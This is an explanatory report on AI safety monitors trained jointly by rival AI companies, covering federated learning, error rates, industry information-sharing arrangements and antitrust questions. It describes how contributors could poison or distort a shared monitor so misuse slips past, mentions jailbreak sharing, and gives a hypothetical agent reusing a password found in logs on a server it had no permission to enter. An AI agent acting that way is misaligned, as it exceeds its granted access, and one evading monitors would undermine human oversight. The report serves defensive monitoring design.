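# Safety monitors trained jointly by competing companies: incentives, reliability and accountability

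## How rival companies can train one safety monitor together

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system and flags misuse by users or dangerous behaviour by the system itself. AI companies usually train such monitors on their own records. A shared monitor is one that several companies train together, and each then runs it on its own users or AI agents. If someone fails to misuse one company's system and tries the same trick on another's, a monitor trained at both companies may catch it. But because the companies compete, each has reasons to withhold information or send false information.

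### What a monitor does

A monitor takes in text and outputs a score for how likely the text is to contain what the company wants to catch. The text can be a user's prompt, the AI model's answer, or the log of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. Many monitors are themselves language models. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) give a model a conversation and a question, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack, and ask for a 1 or a 0. The score is the probability that the model assigns to 1, divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0.

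The company sets a threshold and blocks or reviews any text that scores above it. Blocks vary in harshness. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a mild block, in which requests that trigger the biology monitor on Claude Fable 5 go to another model with weaker biological abilities. For coding agents, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that refuses a single action and returns the reason, so that the agent can try a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. Review can also happen afterwards. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examines each log within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to staff. OpenAI has also added this kind of monitoring to its external deployment of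 GPT-6 Astra, wherever the model uses tools.

### Misses and false alarms

Two rates measure how well a monitor works. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 800 harmful conversations and misses 200. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If only 100 conversations were harmful, the same monitor would catch 80 and still flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be wrong.

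Lowering a monitor's miss rate usually raises its false alarm rate, and vice versa. Anthropic published both rates for its two-stage agent monitor. The first stage, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones when used alone. Adding a slower check of everything the filter flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The harmless sample contained 10,000 real actions, but the dangerous sample contained only 52, so the 17% represents about nine misses and would change considerably with a few more or fewer.

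Companies often choose the threshold based on how many interruptions they will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that a monitor would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the flag rate is a reasonable estimate of the false alarm rate, but it doesn't measure how much harmful traffic the monitor misses.

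The false alarm rate also depends on whose traffic the monitor handles, so each company using a shared monitor has its own pair of error rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the same monitors wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26.05% of those in a harder one. A company that serves schools and a company that serves research chemists could therefore measure very different false alarm rates with identical copies of a shared monitor.

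### Three ways to build a shared monitor

In a hypothetical example, five AI companies, A to E, set up a non-profit to run the project. The companies are contributors because they supply data, labels or changes to the model, and deploying companies because they run the finished monitor on their own systems. The non-profit is the operator, which combines the contributions, trains the monitor and distributes it.

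The simplest arrangement is to pool the raw data. All five companies send conversations labelled harmful or harmless, and the operator trains one model on the whole collection and can check any example. Hospitals have long known why institutions resist this. *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) lists privacy law, anonymisation that fails to hide who a patient is, and the business value of data that cost a lot to collect. It adds that nobody can in practice recall data once others hold copies. AI companies have much the same worries about their users' conversations, which would also show rivals what their customers do.

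In federated learning, each company keeps its own records, trains the monitor on them, and sends the operator only an update, which is the change that training made to the model. The operator therefore cannot see the examples. Rieke and colleagues point out that a developer in this position cannot look at an individual failure to find out why the model got it wrong. Privacy is still incomplete, since models can memorise parts of their training data. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, hides more by showing the operator only the sum of the updates.

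The companies can also exchange artifacts without training a common model. An artifact might be a prompt that got past a safeguard, a set of labels, or a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that lets a company recognise a known file without holding a copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already provides a channel for some exchanges between AI developers. Outside specialists also supply artifacts and tools. OpenAI (2025) detects child sexual abuse material using a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Companies could also share the written rules behind their monitors. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology monitor, produced new training data from them and retrained the monitor, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

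Exchanging artifacts gives companies A to E five related monitors, and each company decides which of the artifacts it receives to use. Pooling and federated learning give them a single model, so they all share its faults.

Training a monitor on data from one setting can improve it in another. Martin and Roger trained a model on conversations about cyberattacks, then tested it on logs of agents taking dangerous actions. It improved 75% as much as it would have if trained on agent logs. The conversations were synthetic and didn't come from competing companies, so the result makes it plausible that one company's data would help another's monitor but doesn't show how much.

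### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues devised federated learning at Google for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). Their method, federated averaging, repeats a short cycle. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides the cycle into five steps, which run as follows for companies A to E.

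1. **Selection.** The operator chooses who takes part in the round. With five companies it can choose all of them.
2. **Broadcast.** The operator sends every company the current monitor. The monitor is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w_t$ for round $t$.
3. **Local training.** Company $k$ adjusts the parameters on its own $n_k$ labelled examples. It repeats the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average error on its examples, $\nabla F_k$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The result is the company's own version, $w_{t+1}^k$, and its update is the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
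4. **Aggregation.** The operator averages the results, giving each company a weight equal to its share of the $n$ examples held by all five.
5. **Model update.** The average becomes the new monitor, and the next round starts from it.

The averaging rule is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $K$ is the number of companies, here five. The weights add up to 1, so averaging the five versions gives the same result as adding the weighted average of the five updates to the old monitor. Here is the calculation for a single parameter, with invented figures.

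| Company | Examples | Weight | Parameter after local training | Weight × parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| B | 300,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| C | 150,000 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| D | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| E | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | | **0.560** |

A plain average includes every submitted value, however extreme. If E, the smallest company, sent 10 instead of 0.80, the new parameter would be 1.02, nearly double what it would otherwise be. Robust aggregation, a family of combining rules that includes the median, is meant to limit this effect. Companies could also abuse the weights. The operator never sees the data, so it relies on each company to report its own $n_k$. If E declared 1,000,000 examples, its weight would rise from 5% to 51%.

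All five companies have to begin each round from the same monitor. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and then averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone.

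### Five companies are not five thousand phones

Researchers call federated learning "cross-silo" when organisations train together and "cross-device" when phones do. Avent and colleagues write that cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 organisations, while cross-device training can involve up to ten billion devices. A phone typically takes part in only one round, the server has no identifier for it, and 5% or more of the phones in a round may drop out. Organisations have identifiers and can take part in every round. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) likewise describes each organisation as expected to stay throughout training.

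When a few companies train a safety monitor together, the operator can keep a record of what company D has sent over many rounds, sign a contract with D and expel it. But a bad company can distort the monitor more than a bad phone could in a system trained across thousands of phones, because one phone barely changes the average, while company A supplies 40% of it. Phone owners also don't compete with each other, whereas Avent and colleagues observe that organisations training together may be competitors, and that a company may worry about improving a rival's model when the rival contributes less and receives the same result.

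Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on projects where organisations train a model together, many of them in healthcare or finance. Every project ran under legal contracts, and every deployed system had a single trusted coordinator. The contracts let members retaliate if another member attacks the project, but they don't prevent the attack. Groups tend to form among organisations of similar size, because the member with the least data otherwise gains the most. One researcher working on fraud detection had to use typical fraud rates from the industry because the partner company would not disclose its own. None of the interviewees were building monitors for AI companies, but that refusal is a bad sign for a project that depends on companies reporting their incidents.

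### Where a contributor can influence the result

A company first influences the monitor through the data it collects. Company C may keep full logs of its agents or only a sample, and may search them for cyberattacks but not for fraud. Cases that C never records cannot enter the training data.

Honest companies can disagree about labels. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Testing a client's network by breaking into it counts as high-risk dual use, and the company aims to block it on Fable 5 until it can better tell who is asking. Company B might serve security firms and label the same request harmless. A single monitor trained on both companies' labels has to apply a standard somewhere between the two. Avent and colleagues list identical inputs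 with different labels as one way participants' data can differ, and suggest that this may call for a separately adapted model for each participant.

Under federated learning, nobody else sees the data behind a company's update, so the company can alter the update after training. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) considers competitors who send distorted updates while keeping an undistorted model for themselves. Such a company can also repair the shared model it gets back by subtracting the effect of its own distortion. If E sends 10 when its true value is 0.80, the extra 9.2, at a weight of 5%, raises the shared parameter by 0.46, to 1.02. E can subtract 0.46 to get the correct value of 0.56, while the other four companies are left with 1.02.

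In the last step, each company uses the finished monitor, setting its own threshold and deciding what a flag triggers. The monitor may therefore block an attack at A but only produce an unread alert for the same attack at B. If B's staff review only the conversations that the monitor flags, they never label the ones it misses, and the next round of training leaves the same gap.

### Free-riding, poisoning and selective reporting

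Free-riding means receiving the shared monitor while contributing little or nothing to it. A company usually does this to save the cost of collecting and labelling data, or to keep valuable data from rivals. The monitor then has fewer examples to learn from, which makes it weaker for everyone, though it learns nothing false.

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting data or updates so that the trained model makes mistakes. A company might do it to damage a rival's product, and an outsider who gains access to a company's data might do it to get a particular kind of misuse past the monitor. The mistakes can be general or limited to inputs the attacker has chosen.

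Selective reporting means withholding cases, or altering their labels or recorded severity, before they enter the shared pool. The company does this to protect itself from embarrassment, regulators or lawsuits, and may not intend to harm the monitor. But the monitor becomes worse at detecting the kinds of incident the company least wants known, and the company's record looks cleaner than it is.

The three overlap in practice. Suppose D relabels 200 conversations about real cyberattacks as harmless. This is selective reporting if D wants to avoid disclosing the conversations, and poisoning if D wants its rivals' monitors to miss such attacks. The data and their effect on the monitor are the same either way. Dorner and colleagues find a similar overlap in the mathematics, where adding random noise to an update, up to a certain size, amounts to hiding a random part of one's data. An operator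 looking at the update alone cannot identify the motive, but the motive still matters for choosing a remedy. A company weighing gains against losses may respond to a fine or a payment, while an attacker determined to do damage whatever the consequences will not.

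## What AI companies share with each other today

AI companies exchange information about attacks on their systems and about dangerous things their models can do, and each company decides how to use what it receives. As of early December 2026, none of the main arrangements is publicly known to involve rivals pooling their records to train one monitor. The nearest thing is OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which it trained with outside help and offers to other organisations. The table starts with the arrangement furthest from joint training.

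| Arrangement | What the participants share | Who trains a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Nobody |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | Incidents and near misses, perhaps also tests and detection rules | Each company, if it wants to |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Each member, separately |
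| OpenAI's image classifier | Access to a finished classifier | OpenAI, with data from a child-protection organisation |
| Companies A to E (hypothetical) | Labelled records or updates | The operator, for all five |

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover. The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

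- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that let someone get round a model's safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share who is behind an attack, or a technical trace that would help others recognise it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

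The members limited the scope to serious risks that existing channels handle badly. Ordinary fraud and harassment therefore seem to fall outside it, although they may make up much of what a company's own monitor deals with.

The agreement also restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses. Members may use the information to detect threats, plan their response to incidents, test models, strengthen safeguards, do safety research, write internal policies and look for weaknesses in their own systems. The two uses that matter most for a shared monitor are improving systems that detect misuse or abnormal behaviour, and generating synthetic data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to close known safety gaps.

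Together, these two uses let a member turn a rival's discovery into training data. Suppose company A finds that people can get weapons advice by presenting their questions as a chemistry exam, and sends the prompt to company B. B can use a language model to write 2,000 variations on the trick, then label them harmful and train its own monitor on them so that it recognises the trick. A doesn't have to hand over any customer's conversation.

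But B can't learn from A's prompt how often people try the trick or what genuine exam questions look like. A monitor trained only on the 2,000 harmful variations might start flagging chemistry students. To keep its false alarm rate down, it also needs training on harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones. The three categories cover only dangerous material, so B has to find the harmless examples in its own traffic, and it may not have enough if few of its users are chemistry students. Unlike exchanging jailbreaks, pooling records would help B get more harmless examples.

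All nine uses are for safety and security only, so B may not use what it learns from A to make its product more capable. The brief doesn't describe a way to check whether members follow this rule. Checking would be hard because the same training data can make a model both safer and better at understanding what its users want.

### What the members have exchanged

AI companies started by sharing publications through the Frontier Model Forum, which arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had also shared security vulnerabilities, whole repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

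The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including documents on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for testing whether they do. This goes further than sharing artifacts, because companies that use a common test set need some agreement on which answers are acceptable. Companies A to E would need the same kind of agreement to label data for a joint monitor. They would probably find reaching it harder than the computing, since they may disagree about requests such as network testing.

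Very little is public about how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share or how useful it is. In its May brief, the Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and says that they led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't give the number of jailbreaks shared, a breakdown by company or the number that were new to the companies that received them. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or whether one or two supply most of the jailbreaks. Even a total would be hard to interpret, because a repository of 1,000 jailbreaks could contain 1,000 different attacks or 50 attacks with 20 wordings each. It would also help to know how many of the shared jailbreaks worked on the recipient's system, and how far the recipient's miss rate fell after retraining.

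Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers and a table of each company's contributions might embarrass a member into leaving. Publishing a total for all six companies, or an average change in miss rates, would carry neither risk.

The Frontier Model Forum's plans would bring it closer to being an operator. It intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI, and to develop, host and distribute more safety tools, including some that are too sensitive to publish. A monitor could be one of those tools, though the Forum hasn't announced one. The Forum also wants clearer legal protection for companies that share, partly because a company may hold back if taking part could trigger a duty to report to regulators.

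In April 2026 AI companies were also sharing information about the copying of their models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, often by sending it huge numbers of questions. A company that notices this pattern can warn the others, as it would about a jailbreak, but it has a stronger commercial motive to do so because a copied model can take customers away from the original. Success in stopping copying would therefore be weak evidence that the same companies will share information that only makes the public safer.

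### Learning from incidents

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an association of technology organisations, published a draft plan for companies to share their failures through a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the alliance has more than 120 members. The named drafters are Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, none of which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

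The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a system for companies to report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. It is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, in which people voluntarily report what went wrong so that the industry can learn from it. SAFE would notify the organisations affected, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish advice. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft sets time limits, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. The proposal calls for independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. NVIDIA has since stepped back from leading the alliance, which Techzine says is moving to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

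SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules that companies can add to their systems. Suppose one of company C's agents finds a password in a log file and tries to use it on a server it has no permission to enter. The password has expired, so the attempt does no harm. C would normally fix the problem and tell nobody. Under SAFE, it could report the sequence of actions, and the other companies could adopt a rule that stops any agent from using credentials it finds in logs. Each company could read the rule, test it on its own agents and reject it if it blocked too much legitimate work. That is much harder with a trained monitor, because people can't easily tell how it works from its millions of parameters.

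However, written rules need a fixed signature to match, and Jacob Krell, a security director at Suzu Labs whom Muncaster quotes, points out that agents' failures often lack one because they are behavioural and vary from one run to the next. The next agent might find its password in an email or guess it. A monitor trained on many such reports could learn to recognise unauthorised access more generally, which supports going beyond SAFE's rules to joint training. Krell also expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since companies almost never publish them. They are the easiest reports for companies to omit, because no outsider knows that anything happened.

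### A planned standards body

The leading companies are also planning a standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

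The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported on 28 September, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody had yet said how it would enforce them. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The resulting plan is modelled on FINRA, but no government agency would supervise the new body as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

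By 13 October the White House and some of the leading companies had released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment and describes it as a path towards self-regulation, but argues that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI open.

A standards body could help a shared monitor without training anything itself. If all the companies defined an incident the same way, their records would be easier to combine. Certified auditors could also visit a contributor and compare what it sent with what it held, which an operator that sees only updates can't do. Both benefits depend on enforcement, which the plan still lacked in September.

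### OpenAI's image classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms have long used hashes to find known images, but a newly made image has no hash, so they need a classifier to catch it. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, connected the classifier to its own tool for reviewing flagged images. With the release, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that explains how a developer trained and tested a model and where the model performs badly. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this type.

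The main outside contributor was the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US non-profit that receives reports of suspected abuse material. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on data from past cases, under access controls. Companies could hardly have pooled the images themselves, because possessing them is a crime in most countries.

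Companies may have pooled some data indirectly. Online platforms send their reports to the Center, so its past cases could include material that OpenAI's competitors found. If so, OpenAI's classifier benefits from its rivals' reporting, though none of them agreed to train a model with it. The companies' contributions would be very uneven because, according to ROOST, a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. A joint monitor for other dangers might start in a similar way, with an independent body that already receives everyone's reports.

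The other companies that OpenAI names acted as testers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from three of them, which can't be combined into one pair of error rates because each company measured something different. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This figure measures how reliable the strongest flags are, but not how many images the classifier missed. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. At invideo AI, which makes video software, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.

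OpenAI's own comparison is easier to interpret. The company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%, and reviewers would look at about 480 fewer harmless images.

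The model card also shows that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish such figures. They also note that OpenAI relies on third-party datasets, and that a classifier trained on another collection, such as the UK's police database, would probably perform differently. Every organisation that uses OpenAI's classifier has the same gap in detection, and none of them can correct it by retraining.

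OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations that apply and are approved. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the Center. They use the classifier through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI keeps the model, decides who may use it and controls future training. Companies A to E would share those decisions, and each could demand a say in exchange for its data.

OpenAI also cooperates on child safety in two looser ways. It takes part in Lantern, a programme in which platforms exchange signals about child exploitation, and it commissioned guidance with Anthropic and Google on what an AI system should do when someone tells it about abuse. In its model card, OpenAI also calls for independent benchmarks that would test all such classifiers in the same way. Rival companies could support a common benchmark without sharing training data, and they could use it to check whether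 a jointly trained monitor was better than their existing ones.

### When cooperation breaks antitrust law

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits the agreements rivals may make. The main provisions are Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. US courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. EU law allows a restrictive agreement if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition.

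Good intentions alone are not a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would have a better defence for a shared monitor, because each would struggle to build one alone. Courts would probably weigh the monitor's effects, which depend on the details of the agreement.

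One danger is that the companies restrict what customers can buy. Suppose A to E agree to block any request the monitor scores above 0.8, and requests for help with testing a network's defences score higher than that. None of the five would then help security firms with this work, even if B would otherwise have served them. The companies can reduce this risk by agreeing on how to detect misuse but letting each choose its own threshold and response to a flag, so that B can still compete for those customers. The labels need the same care, because jointly marking all network testing as harmful would have much the same effect as agreeing to block it.

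An agreement to delay new models would be a more direct restriction. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported the call. Each company is free to slow down on its own, but if they signed a contract not to release any model until the joint monitor could handle it, they would be competitors agreeing to limit supply, however sensible the reason.

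The companies could also learn too much about each other. If they all saw that B's declared examples had risen from 300,000 to 600,000 in three months, they could guess how fast its business was growing. They would learn even more from raw conversations. The Frontier Model Forum's category of dangerous capabilities has a similar problem, because rivals warned that an unreleased model is unusually good at cyberattacks also learn how strong the model is. Companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. An independent operator can limit this by keeping the counts and records to itself and releasing only the finished monitor.

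A third concern is exclusion. If customers or regulators came to expect the joint monitor, a developer that couldn't get it would be at a disadvantage. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, has already accused the dominant US laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez was objecting to who writes the rules, and five large companies that control a monitor would face the same complaint. They could respond by opening membership on published terms or licensing the monitor to outsiders at a reasonable price. Either response would make free-riding easier, since newcomers may have little data to offer.

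The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it hasn't published them. Its narrow scope and list of permitted uses probably help by making it harder for members to turn a discussion of jailbreaks into one about products.

A safe harbour, a rule under which conduct that meets certain conditions doesn't break the law, would give companies more certainty. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains one for companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It keeps the ban on fixing prices and dividing markets. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Congress set the law to expire in September 2025, so its protection depends on renewal.

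A jailbreak that defeats a security control might qualify as a threat indicator. A labelled conversation in which someone asks how to grow a dangerous virus probably would not, because the law concerns attacks on computer systems. The harmless conversations that a monitor needs to keep false alarms low are even less likely to qualify. The EU automatically exempts some joint research agreements. Agreements between competitors qualify only if the companies' combined share of the relevant market is at most 25%, and the largest AI companies could easily exceed that limit together. A safe harbour for joint monitors would have to cover training data as well as warnings, and would need conditions such as an independent operator, separate thresholds and open membership.

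## What a shared monitor gains and what dependence on it risks

No group of AI companies has published results from a jointly trained monitor. Banks and drug companies have tried similar projects, with results ranging from doubled fraud detection on artificial data to improvements of a few per cent on real data.

### What banks and drug companies gained

Swift, the cooperative that runs a messaging network for international payments, worked with 13 financial institutions on a fraud detector trained by federated learning. In its announcement, Swift (2025) reported that the detector was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The result is based entirely on ten million artificial transactions. Whoever generates such data decides what fraud looks like, and real criminals may behave differently. Swift gave no detection or false alarm rates,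 so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. It planned a second phase with real transactions.

MELLODDY, a project of ten pharmaceutical companies, is better evidence because the companies used their real, confidential records. Drug companies run assays, which are laboratory tests of what a compound does in the body, and train models to predict the results for compounds they haven't tested. The project's main paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), describes a dataset of more than 2.6 billion measurements covering over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays.

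Each company ended up with a different model. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies used secure aggregation to jointly train the first part of a neural network, called the trunk. Each company had its own final part, called the head, for its own assays, so nobody had to match one company's assays to another's. AI companies could use the same design where they disagree about labels. The trunk would learn to recognise requests for help with network testing, and company A's head could flag them while company B's let them through.

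All ten drug companies' models improved slightly. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, models that sorted compounds into active and inactive moved 4% closer to a perfect score, and models that predicted a quantity moved 2% closer. The sorting models started with scores between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, so a model at 0.70 would have risen to about 0.712.

The companies also measured how often a model could make a prediction at a chosen level of confidence. This rate rose by a median of 5.5% in an interim analysis, *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022), and the later review puts the median at 12%. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog review by someone who joined the project's early discussions, points out that most of the extra predictions were that a compound would be inactive. The equivalent for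 a safety monitor would be greater confidence that harmless conversations are harmless, which would reduce false alarms more than misses.

Gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for tests of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix* attributes this to overlap between companies, several of which had measured similar things on different compounds. Apheris sells federated learning software, so it has an interest in the result, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that companies A to E would gain most from a shared monitor where they face similar attacks in different forms.

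### Why the Dutch banks stopped

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to pool their transactions instead of training a model by federated learning. According to Computer Weekly, the banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year. *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, by TMNL's chief executive Siegers (2024), describes its purpose as finding unusual patterns that no bank could see alone. If a criminal moves money through accounts at three banks, each bank may see one ordinary payment, while the pooled records show the whole chain.

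A shared monitor wouldn't necessarily catch a cyberattack split between companies. If someone asks company A's system for one part of the attack and company B's system for the rest, each company's copy of the monitor still processes only one part. To connect the parts, the companies would have to pool live conversations as well as training data, which would intrude much more on their users' privacy.

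TMNL used real data but published little about its accuracy. A July 2022 Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in i-AML's *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes*, reports that TMNL had produced about 2,000 alerts but had no measures of their outcomes yet. Some alerts led banks to file reports that prompted further investigation by the authorities. One impressive result comes from a single early pilot, in which TMNL and the Dutch authorities mapped a money-laundering network in two days instead of three weeks.

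ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* explains that the banks planned not to tell TMNL what their investigations found, to comply with privacy law and avoid tipping off suspects. TMNL could refine its models with help from the Dutch financial intelligence unit, but without the banks' findings it couldn't calculate what share of its alerts were correct. An operator that alerts A to E but never learns the outcomes would have the same problem.

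*Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with a new EU regulation on money laundering. A Dutch government annex, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*, compares the regulation with a Dutch bill on the same subject. The bill would have let banks pool the transactions of all customers, except private individuals' transactions below €100. The EU regulation allows pooling only for customers who present a higher risk, or who need further checks to establish whether they do.

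That restriction defeats much of the purpose. A system can't tell which payments are unusual without seeing ordinary ones, and it would be most useful for finding criminals whom no bank yet considers risky. But the privacy objection was also serious, since nearly all the customers under surveillance would have been innocent. NL Times reports that the Dutch parliament and the data protection authority opposed the joint approach on privacy grounds, and that the finance minister wants to reopen the discussion.

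The EU rules apply from July 2027. In a letter to parliament, Dutch ministers describe a smaller European pilot in which banks and financial intelligence units exchange information about specific cases (Tweede Kamer, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering*, 2025). If AI companies could likewise pool only the conversations of suspicious users, a shared monitor would lack the harmless examples it needs to keep false alarms down.

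### Why rare harms should benefit most

A company that already has 100,000 labelled phishing requests will probably learn little from another 400,000. MELLODDY found that extra data kept helping, but by less each time. A company with two examples of a new way to get help with a chemical weapon could learn much more from eight more from its rivals.

Pooling also makes it more likely that at least one company has an example. If the new method turns up at each of the five companies once every two years on average, and cases arrive independently, each company has a 39% chance of seeing at least one case in a given year. The chance that at least one of the five sees a case is 92%. Once one of them has, a shared monitor can start checking for the method at all five.

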